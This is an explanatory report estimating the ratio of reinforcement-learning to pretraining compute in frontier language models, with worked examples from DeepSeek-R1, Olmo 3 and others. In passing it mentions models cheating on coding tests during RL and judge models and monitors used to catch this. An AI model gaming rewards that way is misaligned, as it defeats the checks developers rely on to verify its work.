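# Estimating how much reinforcement learning goes into frontier language models

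## What is being estimated, and in what units

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, called frontier models, and train them in stages. The model first learns from a vast body of existing text. Later it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, and the training system rewards successful attempts. This is called reinforcement learning (RL), and it became central with the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Most developers do not publish how much computation RL uses relative to the first stage, so outsiders have to estimate it.

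The number is useful mainly for forecasting. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, noted in 2025 that OpenAI had apparently used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Meanwhile, the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute can grow faster than the total only while it is a small part of the total, and Epoch AI thought it might catch up within a year. If RL takes 3% as much compute as the first stage, a developer can increase it about thirtyfold before the two are equal. If they are already equal, more RL requires a bigger budget or less compute for the first stage.

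### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large collection of text and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

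Everything after that is post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer and the result is the reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR.

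Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, reserve the term RLVR for training with rewards from an automatic verifier, such as an exact match with a known answer, a suite of software tests or a theorem prover. If a second language model grades the answer, they put the method in another class, although the training loop is otherwise the same. In practice, the two can be combined. Reflection, which built the open-weight model Beam, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a judge model examined coding solutions that had already passed their tests, and that solutions it classed as cheating earned no reward. An outsider who sees only a compute total cannot separate the two kinds of reward, so "RL compute" has to cover both.

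The boundaries between the stages are also sometimes unclear. According to Lambert, many 2026 recipes train several specialist models and then merge them into one; Beam was made this way. The released model's RL total should include the RL used to train every specialist, since all of it contributes to that model. Developers also add a "mid-training" stage on selected data between pretraining and post-training. This matters less, at least where the figures are public. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter version, mid-training and the extension to longer texts together added 5% to the cost of pretraining.

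### One RL update, step by step

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes an RL system as three connected parts: a generator, an environment and a trainer. The generator is a running copy of the model. It receives a task, such as a bug report and the program's code, and makes several complete attempts at it, usually 8 or 16. Each attempt is called a rollout. A rollout may be a single long chain of reasoning, or it may include dozens of turns in which the model runs commands and reads the output.

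The environment supplies the task, the software the model works in, and the check on its work. For a programming task, the environment is typically a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the model's code can run without harming anything. When the attempt ends, the environment runs the tests and returns a score.

The trainer then computes the update. In the most common open method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), it compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing rollout is then 0.75 above the average, and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing rollouts less likely. It then sends the new parameters to the generator, which uses them to produce the next rollouts.

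If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, though the developer still paid to generate it. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, every attempt succeeded on 55% of the problems. In another experiment, the generator started more rollouts than the trainer needed, to avoid waiting for the slowest, and the system threw away 60% of them. The number of tokens a model generates during RL and the number it trains on can therefore differ widely, and an estimator needs both.

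### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Reading or producing a token therefore takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Training on the token also requires a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about 4N FLOP, for a total of about 6N.

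N here means active parameters. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only part of the network. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for each token, so N is 23.4 billion.

For pretraining on D tokens, then:

Pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

For RL, the form that *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses keeps the two token counts apart:

RL FLOP ≈ 2 × N × (tokens sampled) + 6 × N × (tokens trained on)

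When the trainer uses every token, this comes to 8N per token, the figure in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2e25 FLOP (1.2 times ten to the 25th power). During RL, the model generates 500 billion tokens and trains on all of them, which takes 8 × 100 billion × 500 billion = 4e23 FLOP. The RL-to-pretraining ratio is 3.3%. If the developer had trained on only 40% of the generated tokens, RL would have used 2.2e23 FLOP and the ratio would be 1.8%.

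Wasted rollouts are the one common complication that makes 8N too high. The other omissions push the true cost of RL up.

Some versions of GRPO run each rollout through a frozen earlier copy of the model, to keep the new one from drifting too far. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds 2N per token for this, bringing the total to 10N, or 12N if the system also recomputes the probabilities the model gave its tokens when it generated them. At 12N, the invented ratio rises from 3.3% to 5%. That count still excludes the compute used to read prompts and run judge models. Reading prompts takes little compute when the task is a short mathematics question, but a substantial amount when an agent reads files and command output for hours.

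Long texts require extra computation that the 2N and 6N rules leave out. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, uses an operation called attention to compare each token with the tokens before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. It hardly matters in pretraining, where Reflection put attention at about 2% of Beam's FLOP, but it matters more in longer rollouts. Based on the compute table of Besta and colleagues, for a plain model with 100 layers and an internal width of 9,000, which has roughly 97 billion parameters, attention adds about 4% in a text of 4,000 tokens, 30% at 32,000 and nearly 120% at 128,000. (CCL-Bench 1.0 (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses an attention term twice as large, because it also counts the later tokens, which attention leaves out.) Newer designs reduce this work, so the percentages are only a guide, but 8N is clearly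 a worse approximation for a model that works through a software project than for one that solves equations.

Reinforcement learning also uses resources outside the model being trained, and Lambert lists several that small experiments do not show. Language models grade work that no program can check. OpenAI put the compute for monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the compute used by the monitored work. Tasks have also become long. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median software-engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science. Running the sandboxes takes CPUs and memory, which no FLOP formula for the model includes.

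### From operations to GPU-hours

Developers do not rent FLOP. They rent or own graphics processors (GPUs), and the natural unit of their bills is the GPU-hour, one processor in use for one hour whether or not it is busy. The link between the units is utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation differs between the two halves of RL because generating rollouts can leave a chip waiting for memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an A100, an older Nvidia chip that can do 312 trillion FLOP per second but read only 2 trillion bytes per second from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 billion bytes. To produce one token for one rollout, the chip must read all 140 billion bytes, which takes 0.07 seconds, and then do 140 billion FLOP, which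 takes less than a thousandth of a second, so it spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory.

Generating many rollouts at once is more efficient because each read of the parameters serves all of them. According to a calculation in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), generating 32 times as many rollouts at once makes a generation step only 2.32 times as long. A training step on 32 times as many rollouts would take 32 times as long, because training already processes whole texts at once and keeps the arithmetic units busy. But the batch shrinks as short rollouts finish, and a few long ones hold up the whole batch. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that generation took nearly 70% of the time of an RL step on average, and *TIDE* (2026) found that waiting for the longest rollouts could waste up to 30% of GPU-hours.

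Suppose the invented developer uses chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% utilisation when training and 10% when generating.

| Part of the invented run | FLOP | Utilisation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2e25 | 40% | 8.33 million |
| RL: generating 500 billion tokens | 1e23 | 10% | 0.28 million |
| RL: training on those tokens | 3e23 | 40% | 0.21 million |
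| RL in total | 4e23 | | 0.49 million |
| RL-to-pretraining ratio | 3.3% | | 5.8% |

In the same run, generation makes up a quarter of the RL FLOP but 57% of the RL GPU-hours, so its share depends on the unit. Working backwards from software logs can give the wrong total. *Planner-R1* (2025) points out that the utilisation figure in VERL, a widely used RL program, covers only the parameter updates, so a total based on it leaves out generation.

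The utilisation figures in the example are also somewhat simplified. Reflection reached 21% in steady pretraining of Beam, or 18% counting the slow recovery after restarts. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived in the final model. Chen and colleagues measured 10.5% for the trainer in one of their RL runs, where it was idle 30% of the time because rollouts weren't ready. Utilisation also depends on which peak speed is used. Many developers generate rollouts with 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is twice as high as for 16-bit ones, so the same work can count as 10% utilisation against the 16-bit peak or 5% against the 8-bit peak.

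Nobody outside the labs knows the right utilization for closed models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If we apply those RL figures to the invented run and leave pretraining at 40%, the RL stage takes between 0.56 million GPU-hours (at 20%) and 11 million (at 1%), and the higher figure is more than pretraining takes. Because this one assumption is so uncertain, the error from converting between FLOP and GPU-hours can easily be larger than the quantity being estimated.

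Olmo 3 provides a real example of the gap between GPU-hours and FLOP. Morrison and colleagues list about 1.05 million GPU-hours for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. RL for its reasoning version took 68,500 GPU-hours of generation and 27,400 of training, or 9.1% of the pretraining total. The trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, that is 4.8e21 FLOP, or 0.4% of the 1.15e24 used in pretraining. The ratio in GPU-hours is therefore more than twenty times the ratio in FLOP. Counting discarded rollouts and attention would raise the FLOP ratio somewhat, but probably not enough to close the gap. Much of the gap comes from idle hardware. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data. A frontier company has more reason than a research institute to keep its chips busy, so a twentyfold gap is likely near the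 upper end.

### Four meanings of "investment"

A statement that a company "now invests as much in RL as in pretraining" can be about at least four different things.

An estimate can cover the compute in the final training run, which directly produces the released model. The GPU-hour table in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, covers only the line of checkpoints that led to the release. It leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and side experiments. The entry for RL is one run of 763 GPU-hours.

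The estimate can cover all research compute, not only the final training runs. That may change RL's share a good deal, because RL seems to need more trial and error for each final run. Morrison and colleagues attribute 68.5% of pretraining GPU-hours across the Olmo 3 family to development, and 91% to 93% of RL GPU-hours. RL took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining in the final runs and 35% with development included, and a company could truthfully report either figure.

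The estimate can be in dollars. Part of the cost is compute at a market price, for which Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the invented developer pays $16.7 million for pretraining and just under $1 million for RL. But RL also has costs that pretraining does not, mainly for environments, and a FLOP count doesn't include them. Reflection gathered several million tasks for Beam from open collections, outside vendors and its own automated pipelines, then filtered them down to nearly one million. It describes the vendors' tasks as good, hard and expensive.

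The estimate can also measure effort, as the share of a company's staff, or of its suppliers' staff, who write tasks, repair faulty graders and look for ways the model has cheated. A laboratory could have half its researchers on RL while RL used a twentieth of its compute, and an executive's remark about priorities may well refer to staff rather than compute.

From here on, this report mainly estimates the ratio of RL to pretraining in the final training run, measured in FLOP where the evidence allows. This version of the ratio is the most relevant to how much longer RL can grow faster than total compute, and it is the one outsiders can check using published reports. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best documented case. When a source gives only GPU-hours or dollars, the resulting ratio will usually be higher than the FLOP ratio for the same run.

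## Counting compute from the reports of open models

Developers that release a model's weights often publish a technical report with it, and some of these reports contain enough numbers to calculate the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. Pretraining compute is easier to estimate because it requires only the active parameters and the number of tokens. RL compute also requires the number of training steps, the rollouts per step and the average length of a rollout. Multiplying these three gives the number of tokens generated, which the 8N rule converts into FLOP. Most reports leave out at least one of the three, so outsiders have to guess the missing values.

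DeepSeek-R1 is a good test of such guesses because Epoch AI published an estimate soon after the model came out in January 2025, and DeepSeek published its own figures that September.

### The early estimate for DeepSeek-R1

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek first applied RL directly to the V3 base model to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on readable examples of reasoning, and ran RL again to make R1.

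The pretraining side needs no guesswork. DeepSeek gives 14.8 trillion tokens in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP

For RL, Ege Erdil worked out the cost of the R1-Zero run in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Erdil read two of the inputs off DeepSeek's graphs: about 8,000 training steps, and an average of about 4,000 tokens per rollout. DeepSeek had not yet published the batch size. Erdil borrowed it from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper about a small mathematics model, and took it to mean 1,024 questions per step with 64 attempts at each. That gives:

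8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 = 2.1 trillion tokens

8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion = 5.9e23 FLOP

Erdil rounded slightly differently and got 6.1e23. Dividing 5.9e23 by 3.3e24 gives 18%, which Epoch AI later described as about 20%.

The 8 in this formula matches the usual rule only because two of Erdil's adjustments happen to cancel. Erdil allowed 4N for generation instead of 2N because DeepSeek-V3 has an unusual attention mechanism that saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. At a context of around 5,000 tokens, its attention takes about as many operations as its parameters do, whereas in Llama 3 70B, a more conventional model, this happens only at around 50,000. For training, Erdil counted only the backward pass, at 4N, and left out the forward pass that the trainer has to repeat.

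To convert FLOP to dollars, Erdil assumed that RL performed about as many FLOP per chip-hour as pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 2.66 million hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. At the same rate, 6.1e23 FLOP takes about 495,000 H800-hours, which costs about $1 million at $2 an hour.

In Epoch AI's article, Erdil called the batch size the largest source of uncertainty and said that half the assumed value was quite plausible. The later RL for R1 itself might have cost as much again. Erdil left the total at $1 million and thought it about equally likely to be too high or too low.

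Erdil also checked the result against DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek charged customers $1.10 per million output tokens from V3, or $0.30 at a discount, so 2 trillion tokens would have cost between $600,000 and $2.2 million. That range is consistent with the $1 million estimate, but both calculations assume 2 trillion tokens, so an error in that count would affect both.

### DeepSeek's own figures

The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for training R1. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The two larger figures closely match the supplement's description of the hardware: 512 GPUs for 198 hours is 101,376 GPU-hours, and 512 GPUs for 80 hours is 40,960.

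Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The V3 report lists 2,664,000 H800-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2,788,000. R1's 147,000 hours are 5.3% of that total.

Erdil's early estimate of $1 million was too high, at 3.4 times the disclosed total. Erdil modelled only the R1-Zero run, estimating 495,000 GPU-hours when the true figure was 101,000. An error of a factor of five is respectable for an estimate made from two graphs and a borrowed batch size, but it resulted from two much larger errors that partly cancelled each other.

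### A third count, from the training steps

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes the settings that were missing from the January version. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That is 512 rollouts per step and about 5.3 million over the whole run. Erdil's inputs imply 524 million, about a hundred times as many.

Most of the difference comes from the meaning of "batch". *DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 outputs per question and states that "the training batch size is 1024". Erdil took the 1,024 to be questions, but DeepSeek probably meant rollouts, as it does when it gives a batch size in the R1 paper. That would mean 16 questions with 64 attempts each, and Erdil's method would then give 8,000 × 1,024 × 4,000, or 33 billion tokens, instead of 2.1 trillion.

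Each of the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's R1 run almost certainly used 512 rollouts, covering 32 questions. The R1 paper could be misread as reporting 8,192 new rollouts per step, because DeepSeek generated that many at a time and split them into 16 batches. But DeepSeek defines a step as a single update of the model, and says that the run went through its questions 1.6 times. At 32 questions per step, that implies a pool of about 208,000 questions. At 512 questions per step, the pool would have to contain 3.3 million, several times the number of tasks that Reflection kept for Beam in 2026.

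The remaining input is the length of the rollouts, which DeepSeek shows only in a graph. The limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, and the average length jumped when the limit went up. Suppose the average was 4,000 tokens before the change, as Erdil estimated, and 15,000 after it, which is a guess:

8,200 × 512 × 4,000 = 16.8 billion tokens

2,200 × 512 × 15,000 = 16.9 billion tokens

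8 × 37 billion × 33.7 billion = 1.0e22 FLOP

This is 0.3% of pretraining compute. Adding the repeated forward pass, and the pass through a frozen reference model that DeepSeek also describes, would raise it to nearly 0.5%. The share would be small even if the guess about length were too low. If every rollout had run to its limit, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, or 1.9% of pretraining compute under the 8N rule.

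For the same run, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is 18% in the early estimate, 3.8% by DeepSeek's GPU-hours (101,000 for RL and 2,664,000 for pretraining), and about 0.3% by the training steps. The first figure is wrong because of the batch size. The other two are compatible because the chips did far less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining.

Doing 1.0e22 FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours requires about 2.7e13 FLOP per second from each chip. Erdil assumed a peak of 1.5e15 FLOP per second for the H800 with 8-bit numbers, which puts utilisation at about 2%, compared with 23% in V3's pretraining. Erdil had considered a utilisation as low as 5% for RL and judged it unrealistic.

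The run's schedule makes the 2% figure easier to believe. At 16 steps per round of generation, 10,400 steps is 650 rounds, or about 18 minutes per round over 198 hours. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second per request. At that speed, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. With 8,192 rollouts on 512 chips, each chip starts with only 16, and most of those finish early. DeepSeek sped up the longest rollouts with a technique that drafts several tokens at once, so the real times were probably shorter. But after generation, the system still had to remove the model from GPU memory, load and run the reference model, and then load the trainer. Waiting for a few long answers and moving models around must have taken up a large part of the 198 hours.

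*Olmo 3* reports a similar result from the Allen Institute for AI. In a two-hour benchmark of the institute's RL software, the machine that generated rollouts reached 1.01% utilisation, compared with about 41% in pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. The institute's earlier software, used for its previous model, reached 0.30% in the same test.

If Erdil had read the batch size correctly and changed nothing else, the estimate would have been about 8,000 GPU-hours, or $16,000, roughly a thirteenth of the run's true cost. The token count was some 60 times too high and the assumed utilisation about 12 times too high, and the second error cancelled most of the first in the conversion to dollars. In other reconstructions too, I think a dollar figure close to the truth is weak evidence that the FLOP figure behind it is right.

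### Which RL belongs to the released model

The 5.3% for R1 also depends on what one counts, because most of DeepSeek's RL did not act on the weights released as R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the V3 base model on examples that included cleaned outputs from R1-Zero. It then ran a first stage of RL on the fine-tuned model, used the result to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. DeepSeek then started again from the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on those 800,000 examples, and ran a second stage of RL to produce R1.

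The released weights have therefore been through only one stage of RL, which lasted 1,700 steps. Earlier RL affected them only through text they were trained to imitate. DeepSeek does not report how the 41,000 GPU-hours were split between the two stages. If the second stage ran at R1-Zero's pace of about 53 steps an hour, it took about 32 hours on 512 GPUs, or 16,600 GPU-hours, which is 0.6% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain V3.

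The 5% figure describes what R1 needed better than the 0.6% does. A strict definition of the final training run would give 0.6% and treat the rest as data generation, but that seems too strict here. R1 reasons the way it does because earlier models learned to do so by RL, and DeepSeek had to pay for that RL before it could make R1. The 5% is still incomplete, because DeepSeek says it first ran experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and doesn't give the cost of those experiments.

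### Models that learned from another model's reasoning

This problem is worse when another company did the earlier RL. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that two other open models, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, used far less RL compute than R1.

Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model that it derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI took a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second and assumed 30% utilisation:

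140,000 × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.3 = 1.5e23 FLOP

Meta's pretraining of the 405-billion-parameter model took about 4e25 FLOP, so Nvidia's RL used about 0.4% as much compute if it ran at 30% utilisation. That rate is typical of pretraining, and Epoch AI warned that RL might differ. R1-Zero seems to have reached about 3% of the same 16-bit peak, which would lower the ratio to 0.04%. Comparing GPU-hours avoids having to estimate utilisation during RL. If Meta achieved 40% utilisation, its pretraining took about 28 million H100-hours, and Nvidia's RL adds 0.5% to that.

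That percentage is low in large part because the denominator, Meta's pretraining, used about twelve times as much compute as V3's. Nvidia's 140,000 hours are almost exactly what DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero together.

Phi-4-reasoning is small on any measure. Microsoft ran 90 steps of RL on this 14-billion-parameter model, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. Epoch AI took the average length to be 10,000 tokens, the visual midpoint of a graph:

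90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 = 461 million tokens

6 × 14 billion × 461 million = 3.9e19 FLOP

Epoch AI used 6N FLOP per token for this run. Using 8N gives 5.2e19 FLOP, and both estimates are below 0.01% of pretraining compute. The run produced 46,080 rollouts, fewer than R1-Zero produced in its first hundred steps.

Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning both scored well on benchmarks, but each had learned from another developer's model. Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned its model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models could therefore work through a problem at length before their own RL began, because their teachers had been trained with RL. Adding R1's 147,000 GPU-hours to Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL compute roughly doubles the total. But counting all of R1's compute would also be misleading, since one teacher can be used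 to train any number of models. There is no obviously right way to divide a teacher's RL compute among those models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much was used for o3-mini.

Generating the examples also takes compute. Morrison and colleagues report that the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, both for fine-tuning and for removing questions too easy to be useful in RL. That is more than four times the GPU-hours used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the data was generated on AMD's older and slower MI250X chips and served the whole Olmo 3 family. No count of RL includes this work, which may well have used more compute than the RL did.

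The DeepSeek-V3 report lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training, which is 0.2% of pretraining, but DeepSeek notes that this stage transferred reasoning ability from one of its R1-series models.

### Larger RL runs from mid-2025

The open models that followed generally used more RL. MiniMax released the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 in June 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that compares the costs of many models, lists M1's RL stage at three weeks on 512 H800s, or 258,048 GPU-hours and $0.53 million. That is exactly 512 chips times 21 full days, so the figure includes any time the chips were idle. It is 1.75 times the total for R1 and R1-Zero, which used the same type of chip and are similar in size to M1, with its 46 billion active parameters.

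The guide gives a token count for MiniMax-M1's pretraining but no GPU-hours. MiniMax continued pretraining an earlier model of its own for 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 46 billion × 7.5 trillion = 2.1e24 FLOP. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, that is about 1.7 million H800-hours, and RL comes to 15% of it. The denominator should also include the earlier model's pretraining. If that took another 7.5 trillion tokens, the ratio would be below 8%.

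The result is even less certain in FLOP, because it depends on utilisation. Assuming a 16-bit peak of 1e15 FLOP per second per GPU and the 5% to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the three weeks of RL used between 4.6e22 and 1.9e23 FLOP, or 2% to 9% of the compute used for continued pretraining. At the utilisation that R1-Zero seems to have had, the share would be just over 1%.

The Allen Institute recorded how long the stages of its work on Olmo 3 took, so they can be compared by time on the cluster. The work from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s. Pretraining and the related stages took about 47 of those days. Post-training took about 9, of which the final RL runs took 5, with at least one day lost to unstable hardware or software. Post-training therefore took about 19% as long as pretraining,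 but that figure includes fine-tuning, preference training and repeated runs to find good settings, as well as RL.

The institute later continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extension took 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of pretraining. If the first five days also ran on 224 GPUs, the total is 140,000 GPU-hours, or 13%. The 95,900 GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues recorded for RL probably cover much the same run, so adding them to this total would count some compute twice. Their figure splits 2.5 to 1 between generation and training, as expected if 20 of the 28 eight-GPU machines in the long run generated rollouts and 8 trained on them.

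The extra three weeks of RL raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1. So the first release came out well before RL had stopped improving the model, and that release's ratio mainly reflected its date.

Second-hand tables can mix up such versions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1.376 million H100-hours and $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1. That total equals 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, so it covers Olmo 3 but not the extension that distinguishes Olmo 3.1.

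GPU-hours can also fall without any change in the amount of RL. With its old software, the institute needed 14 days on nine machines for one pass through the training questions of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. It then changed the software to start a new rollout as soon as another finished and to update the generator's parameters while rollouts were in progress. The same pass then took 7 days on five machines. This cut the machine time by 72%, and a ratio in GPU-hours would have fallen by as much.

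The most prominent statement of this period came from the DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report of December 2025, which put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The report gives no upper limit. The figure covers all post-training, though RL was probably most of it. It is also a share of cost, so the share of FLOP may be much lower. If the pretraining in question is V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours, 10% is 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for R1. DeepSeek's share rose from 0.2% for V3 to 5% for R1 and more than 10% for V3.2 in about a year.

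RL's share of training compute can't always be calculated, even for models with public weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, the guide lists 2.1 million H100-hours but doesn't give the number of training tokens or break down the hours by stage, so RL could be 1% of the total or half of it.

| Model | Date | Unit | Ratio to pretraining | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
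| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | GPU-hours | 0.2% | All post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, early estimate | January 2025 | FLOP | 18% | RL, with a batch size that was too large |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from training steps | January 2025 | FLOP | About 0.3% | RL, with assumed rollout lengths |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, disclosed | January 2025 | GPU-hours | 3.8% | RL |
| DeepSeek-R1, disclosed | January 2025 | GPU-hours | 5.3% | R1-Zero, data creation and R1, against all of V3's training |
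| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | FLOP | 0.4% | RL at an assumed 30% utilisation, without the teacher |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | FLOP | Under 0.01% | RL, without the teacher |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | GPU-hours | About 15%, or less | RL, against an estimate for continued pretraining only |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | November 2025 | FLOP | 0.4% | Tokens that the trainer processed |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | November 2025 | GPU-hours | 9.1% | Logged generation and training |
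| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | GPU-hours | About 13% | First RL run and its extension |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Cost | Over 10% | All post-training |

Every ratio above 1% in the table is in GPU-hours or cost, except the early estimate for R1-Zero, which was wrong. Where both units are available, the GPU-hour ratio is 12 times the FLOP ratio for R1-Zero and more than 20 times for Olmo 3. Judging by these models, RL in 2025 used a noticeable share of the hardware budget but a very small share of the FLOPs.

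### From open models to closed ones

An open model that performs as well as a closed one may not have used a similar amount of RL, because models trained in very different ways reach similar scores. Epoch AI relied on similar performance when it used R1 as a rough guide to o1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, DeepSeek's supplement lists 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1.

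RL alone raised R1-Zero's score on the same test from 15.6% to 77.9% and used 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the 800,000 examples from the R1 project, without any RL. That model scored 70.3% in the Allen Institute's tests. Someone who inferred RL compute from the scores would have wrongly attributed most of R1-Zero's total to this model.

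The stage-by-stage scores of the institute's own 7-billion-parameter model show the same thing. It scored 69.6% on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning, 74.6% after preference training and 73.2% after 1,000 steps of RL, so RL did not improve its score on this test. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 72.7 to 74.1. These results come from single runs, so a difference of a point or two may be noise. Even so, the model had most of its mathematical ability before RL began.

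A frontier developer may have no stronger reasoning model to copy, as OpenAI had none when it trained o1. R1-Zero is the closest open equivalent, since DeepSeek gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate before RL. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in the pretraining data for its base model, V3, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them.

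R1-Zero reached roughly o1's level in competition mathematics in early 2025 with about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL on a good base model. OpenAI may have used much more for o1, either because its methods were less efficient or because it trained a larger model. DeepSeek's accounts don't rule that out, and they don't set an upper limit on how much compute a developer with far more chips would choose to use once it was clear that RL worked.

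## Charts and statements from closed developers

OpenAI has shown how o1 and o3 compare in RL compute, but outsiders do not know how much either model used. To estimate the amount from such a comparison, they have to supply an absolute figure, and often the unit too. Public statements from Anthropic, xAI and Cursor have similar gaps.

### OpenAI's chart for o3

OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025 with a livestream that included a graph of AIME scores against training compute. The final version of o3 had ten times the compute of o1. According to Epoch AI, the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the graph, so viewers had to work out what kind of compute the axis measured.

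Epoch AI concluded that the graph's compute axis most likely showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph has a ten-thousandth as much compute as o3, yet it scores about 25%. If the axis showed total compute and o3's total was 4e25 FLOP, the earliest o1 would have had 4e21 FLOP, enough to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on about 95 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's base model had about 800 times that much and scored only 15.6% on AIME 2024 before RL. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing. If the axis shows RL compute, the points are probably just copies of the model that OpenAI saved during RL.

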